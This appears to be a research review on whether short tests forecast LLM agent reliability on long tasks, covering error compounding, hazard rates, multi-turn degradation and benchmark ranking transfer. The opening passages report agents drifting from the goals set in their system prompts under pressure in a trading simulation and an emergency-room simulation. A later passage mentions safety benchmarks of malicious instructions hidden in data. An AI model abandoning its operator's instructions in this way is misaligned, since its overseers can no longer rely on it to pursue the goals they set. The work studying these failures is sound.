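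Menon and colleagues also tried a simpler test that might have predicted these results. They put a profit goal in the system prompt and a low-emissions goal in a user message directly after it, then checked which goal the agent followed over ten quarters without any other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, which fits their resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had readily inherited drift. The Gemini models nearly always followed the user, although they had adopted an edited system prompt without trouble. With so few models this is weak evidence, but here a plausible short test ranked models differently from their longer behaviour.

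Even drift in one task may not predict drift in another. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pressured it to rank them by medical need. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning drifted under ordinary pressure, although they had kept to their goal in the trading task. An agent that drifts in the emergency room task puts the sickest patients first, so the score may partly reflect values it learned in training.

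### Is copied behaviour a form of interference?

After a goal switch, one instruction competes with dozens of quarters of contrary behaviour, much as one current value competes with many old ones in Wang and Sun's interference test. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes interference to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. In its account, old entries still receive weight, and together they outweigh the current one. A similar process could make an agent repeat its old trades.

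However, the random-string experiment suggests a different fault, because the agent copied those replies even though they contained no old value or goal that it could have confused with the current one. Proactive interference explains drift under pressure without a goal switch even less well, because the correct goal is the oldest item in the context and the distractions come later. Psychologists call this retroactive interference. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* found that a model's resistance to it is only weakly related to its resistance to proactive interference. A proactive interference score is therefore more likely to predict whether an agent can move on from a finished phase than whether it can resist persuasion.

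Card sorting may be closer to goal switching, because it requires the model to abandon a rule that used to work. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents with tools, changing the target group of tools from A to B to C and back to A. When the target changed to C, which was new, Claude Opus 4.8 used the right tools but added others, and the target group's share averaged 0.34 over six runs. When the target returned to A, the share was 0.97. GPT-5.5 also added unnecessary tools after the change to C. Even a close adaptation of card sorting can therefore produce errors other than perseveration.

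### Facts that agents see but do not use

*TIDE* (2026) measures the delay between seeing an object and using it in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Whenever the agent handles an object that the task requires, the delay is

d = t − (last step before t at which the object was visible)

and the score for a run is the average of these delays. If the agent last saw a mug at step 4 and picks it up at step 9, the delay is 5. Successful runs clustered around short delays, while failed runs had a long tail of much longer ones. *TIDE* interprets this as a failure to reason over information from far back in the run.

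One would expect the same result if memory made no difference, because a successful run ends when the agent finishes the chore, while a failed run can continue until the step limit, which leaves room for longer delays. The comparison groups runs only by outcome, so it can't separate poor recall from slow progress. It also leaves out objects that the agent saw but never touched, which may be the clearest cases of forgetting. A better test would use the same object and vary the number of steps between when the agent sees it and when the agent needs it.

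*TIDE* also limited how much history the agent could see and found that most of the benefit came from the five most recent turns. Agents may make poor use of older facts, or their tasks may rarely require them. Neither would be evidence of interference in particular, because an object the agent saw long ago may not have moved since. Guo and colleagues found that models could find a value in a long prompt when nothing had overwritten it, so the age of a fact and the number of competing facts need separate tests.

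Outdated memories provide a closer match. *STALE* (2026) tests 400 situations in which new information implies that something an assistant remembers about its user is no longer true. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the update, and they often accepted the premise of questions based on the old fact. In *When Does Memory Help?*, even agents with a complete and accurate transcript ignored up to half of the facts they held in episodes involving several facts. This resembles the result from Guo and colleagues' probes, where the current value was present inside the model but did not determine its answer. The resemblance is only partial, because an agent can ignore a fact without using an older one in its place.

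*Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) calls such failures functionally analogous to proactive interference, without assuming that agents and people share a mechanism. It separates errors that arise before the right memory reaches the model from those that arise afterwards. Only the second kind is comparable to the errors in Wang and Sun's test, where the right value is always in the prompt. In the study, misleading memories had more influence when they carried signs of authority or were presented as lasting updates than when they were merely recent. Wang and Sun's test can't measure this weakness because all its updates look alike.

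Agents also lose track of values that have not changed. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents preserve exact values they receive during a task. Every model failed to reproduce an 8,192-byte web address from earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.1, which resisted drift best in the trading experiments, scored 0.47 on tasks about keeping values intact, while its predecessor GPT-5 scored 0.80. Of GPT-5.1's 51 failures across the benchmark, 21 involved a wrong value and 4 an altered one. Holding a goal and preserving a value seem to be separate abilities, so a forecast of one may be of little use in predicting the other.

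### Losing the thread in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks in a single message or one piece at a time. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. The answer is five hours. When the task is split across messages, the melting comes last, so a model that answers too early may say three hours and then have to correct itself.

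Performance fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. Listing the same pieces in one message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The 90th percentile score fell by 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models could often still solve the task, but much less consistently.

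Forgetting the earlier pieces can explain only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o's average score fell from 93.0 to 59.1 when the information came in pieces. A final message that repeated all the pieces raised the score to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list on its own. The main difference was the conversation before the list, which included the model's own premature answers. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on such answers, even when the answers were wrong.

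Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, scoring performance from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least in conversation, at 0.137, while Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and the older GPT-4o lost 0.193. Grok had the best score when it received the whole instruction at once.

Li and colleagues tested how a model's own words affect it by replacing its earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and asking it to answer the last message again. The average score rose by only 0.027, but scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. In a smaller sample, repeating the word to match the length of the original replies gave almost exactly the same gain as using it once, so a shorter context does not explain the effect.

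They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of them. That figure probably overstates the influence of individual replies, because the sample contained only bad outcomes and each conversation had about six chances to improve. Some would have improved if the researchers had rerun them without replacing anything. When they reran the most influential replacement in 60 conversations, the effect went in the same direction across all three runs in only 72% of cases.

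Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because of a gap between what the user intends and what the model understands, not a lack of ability. Their remedy reduced the performance loss across a range of models. If they are right, getting lost in conversation may reveal little about an agent that receives complete instructions at the start, as in the trading task. The finding that a model's own replies can harm its performance would still matter for agents, since they continually read their own earlier output.

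Studies of real conversations are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 two questions later. But follow-up questions may be harder, a problem Laban and colleagues avoided by keeping the task the same.

Among the short tests, n-back comes closest to this failure, because there too some models lost the task as their errors accumulated.

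### What goes wrong in ordinary runs

The trading and conversation experiments provoke particular failures, so they can't show how often these occur in ordinary work. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and robot-simulation tasks. They sorted the failures into seven categories, which can overlap. Two of the categories look the same from outside but have different causes. In a memory limitation, the information has dropped out of the context, while in what they call catastrophic forgetting, it is still there but the agent overlooks it. For example, a user forbids any change to the payments tables, and the agent later proposes deleting an index from one of them.

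A short test whose prompt contains all the relevant information can measure only the second problem. Using old information also isn't always a sign of interference. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent keeps writing queries for an old database layout because it never checks whether the layout has changed. The current layout never entered its context, so better resistance to interference wouldn't have helped.

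Memory limitations, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions made up 27.5% of the failures. The rest involved the environment, instructions, planning or accumulated errors. A language model labeled the failures. Its agreement with a human on 40 runs was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between two human experts was lower, at 0.61.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, that planning matters more than memory. They studied 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks, using human labels to locate the mistakes and a language model to classify 6,967 of them. Invalid actions were the most common type, but they mostly followed from earlier mistakes. The mistakes that started a failure were mainly in reasoning and planning. This limits how many failures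 an interference test could predict, but the size of that limit is uncertain because a bad plan can result from an outdated fact. Two language models agreed fairly well on a mistake's broad family (0.66 on the same scale) but poorly on its exact type (0.30).

After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Recovery depended heavily on the task, in ways that a test of the model alone would not show. Software agents often missed their own errors but recovered because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Computer-use agents were more likely to notice an error but remain stuck.

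Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Differences between runs can produce this pattern even if errors don't cause more errors. Suppose that 90% of runs have a 1% chance of error at each step, the other 10% have a 60% chance, and no error affects the next step. Most errors then occur in that 10% of runs, so across all runs a step is about 15 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. To show that errors cause more errors, researchers have to change the earlier steps while keeping the model and task the same, as experiments on self-conditioning do.

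## Can accuracy on single steps forecast success on long tasks?

The simplest forecast for a long task assumes that errors have no effect on one another. Suppose a task has t steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then

success over t steps = p^t

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to get the horizon length H, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s:

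H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If p is 0.99, an agent has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing 69 steps. If p is 0.999, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the horizon ten times as long. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 only extends the horizon from about three steps to between six and seven. Requiring a higher success rate also shortens the horizon sharply. The agent with an even chance of completing 693 steps can complete only 10 if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

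### Near-perfect scores hide large differences

If these assumptions held, a short test would only need to measure p, but it would have to do so very precisely. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level. Each model then has to answer roughly this many independent items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

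Distinguishing a model with a single-step accuracy of 0.99 from one with 0.999 takes about 1,050 test items per model. Distinguishing 0.999 from 0.9999, which is also a tenfold difference in horizon, takes about ten times as many.

On a 200-item diagnostic, the weaker of the first two models makes two errors on average, and the stronger one usually makes none. If the stronger model has a perfect score, the difference is statistically significant only when the weaker one makes at least six errors, which happens less than 2% of the time. A perfect score is also a poor guide to a single model's horizon. The model's true accuracy could be 98.5%, which gives a horizon of about 46 steps, or high enough to give a horizon of thousands.

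A thousand short prompts cost far less than long agent runs, so adding items would solve part of the problem. But the items have to be independent, and answers within one session of a heavily loaded interference test tend to be mostly right or mostly wrong together. The answer key also has to be almost flawless, because one wrong entry in a thousand is as large as the better model's error rate. Harder items would keep scores below the ceiling, but the forecast would then depend on whether models that do well on hard items also make fewer slips on easy ones.

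### A long task made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions behind the formula with a running sum. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. The model gets all the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to carry out the plan.

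The experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without intermediate reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. A constant step accuracy of 95.5% would produce that result. First-step accuracy was higher than that, so it would have forecast a much longer horizon. It also would not have predicted the differences between models, because the larger ones lasted considerably longer despite starting with almost the same accuracy.

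Tests of the separate parts of the task would have been just as misleading. The models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up each number. Cognitive diagnostics could mislead in the same way, because they isolate one capacity on purpose.

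One mistake makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model made the right change to its previous total. Accuracy still fell over time, so the models were making new mistakes as well as carrying old ones forward. The decline might have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with controlled shares of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

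With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained nearly perfect. Larger size therefore largely prevented the loss of accuracy from longer context, at least over 100 turns. But even the largest models became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. A model becomes more likely to err once its own earlier errors are in its context, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The experiment provides causal evidence for this effect that ordinary agent runs can't.

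Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train these models to solve the task rather than continue the text in front of them, and the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they worked out each turn from scratch. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

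Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six when answering directly. With reasoning, and with accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are from 2025 and several generations of models have appeared since, but they illustrate the ceiling problem. If the formula held, step accuracy would be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini, and both models would probably get a perfect score on a 200-item test of single steps.

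More recent work has found similar effects on other tasks. *Pigeonholing* (2026) planted wrong answers in the context and found that accuracy dropped by 10–42% after one and by 24–62% after five. The planted answers were random choices, so the models were not just repeating errors they already tended to make. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but the decline was much smaller when the model ran in OpenAI's coding scaffold, Codex CLI. The rate of decline therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

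### Error rates that change during a task

The formula p^t is a special case of one that needs fewer assumptions. If success still requires every step to be right, then

success over t steps = π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ

where πᵢ is the chance of getting step i right after getting all the earlier ones right. Statisticians call 1 − πᵢ the hazard at step i. If the hazard rises during a task, success falls faster than early accuracy suggests, and if it declines, success falls more slowly.

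Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found the faster kind of fall. They asked GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models to repeat one operation many times in a single answer, such as moving every letter of a string one place along the alphabet. A constant error rate fitted none of their 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed near 100% up to a certain length and then collapsed. They describe this with

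success over N steps = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the initial error rate and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each additional step. Suppose β₀ is 0.0001 and α is 1.03. Success is then 98% at 50 steps, 83% at 100, 29% at 150 and below 0.1% at 200. Someone who saw only the result at 50 steps and assumed a constant error rate would forecast 92% at 200. Other curves with a similar cliff fitted the data about as well, so the study establishes the collapse but not this particular law. It also doesn't establish self-conditioning, because longer strings might make every step harder, including the first.

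*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how the hazard can rise because the task itself changes. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. It had to number each record, add two integers, and report whether it had seen the record's code before. It numbered every record correctly across 20 runs (8,000 steps), and its error rate on the other routine work changed little. But its hazard of misjudging whether a code was new rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. At the first-half rate, 47% of runs would have finished without such an error, but only 1 of the 20 did.

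Late in the run, the task began to include codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and the model missed many of them. It missed codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often in the second half than in the first. However, it wrongly reported new codes as old 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. Serval notes that these false reports are compatible with proactive interference from the growing list of codes. An interference test might therefore have predicted them better than the model's accuracy on the first hundred records.

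Errors that cluster in certain tasks or runs have the opposite effect, making success on long tasks more likely than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent's step accuracy is 99.9% on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 98.95%, so the formula predicts 12% success over 200 steps. The agent would actually succeed on 42% of tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half.

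Difficulty also varies within a task. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated the chance of success from successive points in 60 software-repair runs to find the step where each run went wrong. The median step was 27% of the way through the run. Nine runs went wrong within the first five steps, and another nine only at the last step. Average step accuracy can't distinguish an agent that chooses bad plans from one that submits unfinished work.

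### Do agents have a half-life?

Researchers can use METR's time horizons to study these curves in more realistic tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For example, GPT-4's time horizon is 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. Its time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

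success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the time horizon at 50% success. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of the one-day tasks would complete a quarter of the two-day tasks. The horizon at 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this predicts 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

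The horizons at 50% and 80% success had almost the same doubling time, 212 and 213 days. Constant hazard would also explain this, because halving the hazard every seven months would double every horizon in that time. But so would any other success curve that has the same shape for all models, because the ratio between the two horizons would stay fixed.

Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on the same data, starts from steps instead of minutes. Success is again the product of the conditional probabilities π₁ to πₙ, which is the same as

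success = exp(−total surprisal), where total surprisal = −ln π₁ − ln π₂ − … − ln πₙ

Ududec assumes that total surprisal grows roughly as a power of the number of steps. The average hazard is constant if the exponent is 1 and rises if it is larger. With METR's standard curve, groups of models tended to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. These correlations between models disappeared when Ududec fitted the step-based model.

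Correlations between tasks remained, and Ududec had no firm explanation for them. These correlations suggest that groups of tasks share something besides their length. If they require the same ability, a diagnostic of that ability could improve the forecast, but what they share may only be their source.

Ord later changed position. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted a new analysis that fitted

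success on a task of length t = exp(−(t / c)^k)

where c sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and declines if k is smaller. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The choice of curve makes a large difference to any forecast of high reliability. This one gives a horizon at 99% success that is only a twentieth of the figure from METR's curve, and the two fit the data about equally well.

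However, a declining curve across tasks doesn't show that the hazard declines within a task. If each task has a constant hazard but some are riskier per minute than others, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the safer ones, and the combined curve flattens. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's kind of curve can never rule out a rising hazard, and uses repeated runs to investigate further. If a task has a constant hazard h per minute, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

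e^(−ht) × e^(−ht) = e^(−h × 2t)

which is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally risky task twice as long. This holds for any mixture of safe and risky tasks. Pairs of runs should therefore both succeed on one-hour tasks as often as single runs succeed on two-hour tasks.

In METR's data, leading models succeeded on both of two runs of a task about as often as they succeeded on a single run of a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which implies that the hazard rises with length. Zhao found no evidence of a declining hazard in any of the main analyses, but the evidence for a rising one is less secure. It disappeared in the newer of two data releases when Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timing people. The calculation also assumes that long tasks are not inherently riskier per minute than short ones. Without that assumption, the result could mean only that a task's difficulty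 for agents grows faster than the time it takes people. Researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths to settle this.

### When a mistake is not final

Agents can also recover from errors, which the formula rules out. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one error. But *ReflectPO* (2026) used a language model to judge runs by Qwen3-8B on two agent benchmarks, and found that the agent later corrected only about 19% of its faulty steps.

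*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how much recovery could matter. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of permanent failure. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. An agent without recovery would need to cut its error rate from 3% to about 0.6% to match that. On a test of step accuracy, an agent with 99.4% accuracy and no recovery would score higher than one with 97% accuracy and a 25% chance of recovery per step, although the two are about equally likely to survive 100 steps.

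These numbers are only illustrative, but real models can also be accurate and still recover poorly from errors. Serval's Qwen3-8B never lost count by itself. When Serval altered one of its answers so that the count was 10 too high, it continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own reasoning errors without help, while the most accurate model corrected only 16.7%. The more accurate model's few errors may have been harder to correct, so the comparison doesn't show that it was worse at correction in general.

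To recover from an error, an agent must act on evidence of it, and agents often fail to do so. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

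In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested experimentally how well models recover from errors. They saved 319 states in which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each. They measured the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that the model got right. These entries usually included the wrong one. The score was 51% when the model received a neutral note and 66% when it received a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value. When they instead edited the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the score fell from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the plan.

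In the running-sum experiments, models were more accurate when their history was free of errors. Errors in that task existed only in the conversation, whereas an agent that has ordered the wrong stock needs to know about its mistake to fix it. A model that ignores its past errors entirely may therefore avoid self-conditioning and still be a poor agent.

A diagnostic built to forecast success on long tasks would therefore need to run for hundreds of steps, with equally difficult items early and late, to show how the error rate changes. It would also need to compare accuracy after error-free histories with accuracy after histories of the same length that contain mistakes. To measure recovery, it would plant an error with lasting effects, provide evidence of it, and record how often the agent repairs the damage. Recovery may be easier to measure than step accuracy, because strong models are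 still far from perfect at it. If an agent repairs about half of its planted errors, 100 independent trials are enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points.

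## Do models that lead on short tasks also lead on long ones?

Short agent tasks should predict performance on long ones better than cognitive tests do, because they involve the same tools, scaffold and kind of work. If short tasks don't predict it well, cognitive tests such as card sorting or n-back are unlikely to.

Khanal and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They sorted 396 tasks into four bands by the time a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 2 hours or more. In every band, software engineering, web research and document processing have 33 tasks each. Ten open models attempted each task three times in a plain scaffold and three times in one with an added notepad, for 23,392 completed runs. The notepad helped none of the models on the longer tasks. In the plain scaffold, average pass@1 was 76% in the shortest band, then 60%, 51% and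 52% in the longer ones.

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. With partial credit for completed subtasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its length for an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. No run exceeded 70 steps, so results on even the longest tasks are weak evidence about agents that run for hundreds of steps.

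The study also tried to detect meltdowns, in which an agent loops, contradicts itself or invents results. It uses the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. H is 0 if all five calls use the same tool and 2.32 if each uses a different one. A meltdown starts when H exceeds 1.711 and is higher than it was five steps earlier. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the best models on the longest tasks, had the highest meltdown rates there, at 19% and 13%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the ambitious strategies of strong models. But H exceeds 1.711 only when five calls use at least four different tools, which can be a sensible way to work, and an agent stuck repeating one call has an entropy of 0. The measure may detect variety rather than collapse, so it would be a poor outcome measure for a diagnostic.

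### A lead of two tasks

Khanal and colleagues conclude that model rankings on short and long tasks diverge substantially, and they advise against choosing a model by its score on short tasks. Their main example is GLM-4.5 Air, which ranked first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. Across all ten models, however, the Spearman correlation between these two rankings is about 0.80, so a model's rank on the shortest tasks predicts its rank on the longest fairly well. Among the top four models, the correlation is about −0.5.

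Both correlations come from the paper's main results. Its table of partial-credit scores also lists pass@1, with slightly different values for what should be the same runs:

| Model | Shortest band, main results | Longest band, main results | Shortest band, partial-credit table | Longest band, partial-credit table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% | 91% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% | 94% | 81% |
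| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% | 95% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% | 93% | 82% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% | 77% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% | 73% | 50% |

In the partial-credit table, GLM-4.5 Air ranks last of the top four models in both bands. The correlation among those four becomes 0.8, and the correlation across all ten rises to about 0.92. The main results are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests that they count one result for each of the 99 tasks in a band, while the partial-credit table may average all three runs. If so, the −0.5 comes from the noisier figures. It also depends on a small difference, since GLM-4.5 Air's 94.9% and DeepSeek V3's 92.9% are only two tasks apart. The 0.8 is weak evidence too, because four models in random order would match at least that well one time in six.

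Even without noise, the correlation among the top four should be lower than among all ten. This effect is called range restriction: a correlation shrinks when the subjects have similar scores on the predictor. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

r(narrow) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the full group and u is the standard deviation of the predictor in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation in the full group. In the partial-credit table, the ordinary correlation between short and long pass@1 is 0.91 across the ten models. The short scores of the top four are about 13 times less spread out, so u is about 0.076 and the formula gives a correlation of less than 0.2.

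Operators face this problem because they usually choose among strong models. A diagnostic tested on models ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters can show a high correlation just because it separates weak models from strong ones. An operator could not infer from that correlation how well the diagnostic separates the best four models.

Comparing models with similar scores on short tasks provides better evidence for Khanal and colleagues' advice. In the main results, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B differed by one task in the shortest band and by 20 percentage points in the longest. The gap in the longest band was almost as large in the partial-credit table. GLM-4.5 Air also finished well behind the other three leaders on the longest tasks in both tables, which would have been hard to predict from the short-task scores.

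The kind of work explains part of this. In the two longer bands combined, GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 77% of software tasks and 50% of web research tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 12% of software tasks and 68% of web research tasks. Across the ten models, success rates on these longer software and web research tasks have a rank correlation of about 0.79. Changing the kind of work therefore changed the models' ranking at least as much as changing the length did.

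### From one benchmark to another

In the industrial-agent contest discussed in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel and colleagues), public and hidden rankings for execution correlated at only −0.13, which seems to show that rankings can fail to transfer even within one field. But the original analysis, *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 20 of the 149 registered teams had a planning entry in the hidden evaluation, and only 13 had an execution entry. Every entry also used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest compared prompts and workflows and provides no evidence about how models rank.

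The scores were also coarse. The public and hidden evaluations had 11 scenarios each, so one scenario was worth nine percentage points, and the 13 execution teams had only five distinct public scores among them. An entry equivalent to the starter template tied for the highest public planning score. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on the hidden evaluation, which favours lucky results, and the average planning score fell by 11 points. The hidden scenarios also involved new classes of equipment. With only 13 teams, the execution result isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, or even to establish that the ranking failed to transfer.

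Patel and colleagues also cite *General agent evaluation*, in which Bandel and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. Differences in how similar the tasks are may explain some of that range. Model rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, correlated only moderately with rankings on three static question sets (0.44 to 0.67). But across 12 models, rankings on its spatial planning tasks had a correlation of 0.895 with rankings on a separate interactive benchmark of physical tasks.

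Safety rankings may transfer less well than ability rankings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 1 means all the rankings agree. For four rankings without ties, this implies an average Spearman correlation of about −0.2 between pairs. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks and the safest on a third. The benchmarks cover different risks, such as harmful requests and malicious instructions hidden in data, so their rankings need not agree. But this also means that a model's score on one safety benchmark may not predict other kinds of safe behaviour, such as resistance to goal drift.

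Transfer also depends on whether the ranking is of models or of complete agents. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks. On the nine for which they report separate figures, the consistency of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. They calculate the second figure as

consistency = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

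Here M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, MT the variance from models suiting particular tasks, MS the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E the remaining noise, with t tasks and s scaffolds. If M and MS are equal, the consistency can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.67 with two, however many tasks the benchmark has. In the actual data, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the consistency of any benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10.

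A diagnostic run on a model alone can reflect M but not how well the model works with an operator's scaffold. On Online-Mind2Web, a browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between model rankings from different scaffolds at 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. If the true value is that low, even a perfect measure of the model would poorly predict the ranking of the finished agents.

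### Forecasting from the first hours

An operator could also start the real task and extrapolate from the early results. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) tested five models on 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and theorem proving, with three 12-hour runs per task. Agents could submit work repeatedly and receive feedback. Averaged over tasks, the best score so far closely followed

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

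where Smax is the ceiling, tmid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. With a ceiling of 60, a tmid of one hour and a β of 0.5, the score would be 30 after one hour, 40 after four and 48 after sixteen.

When the researchers fitted this curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted each model's average score over the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point. That is good, but it was not a hard test, because the averages rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. The same kind of curve also fitted 72-hour runs by two models on 18 tasks, but the researchers used data from the whole period, so they did not test a 72-hour forecast.

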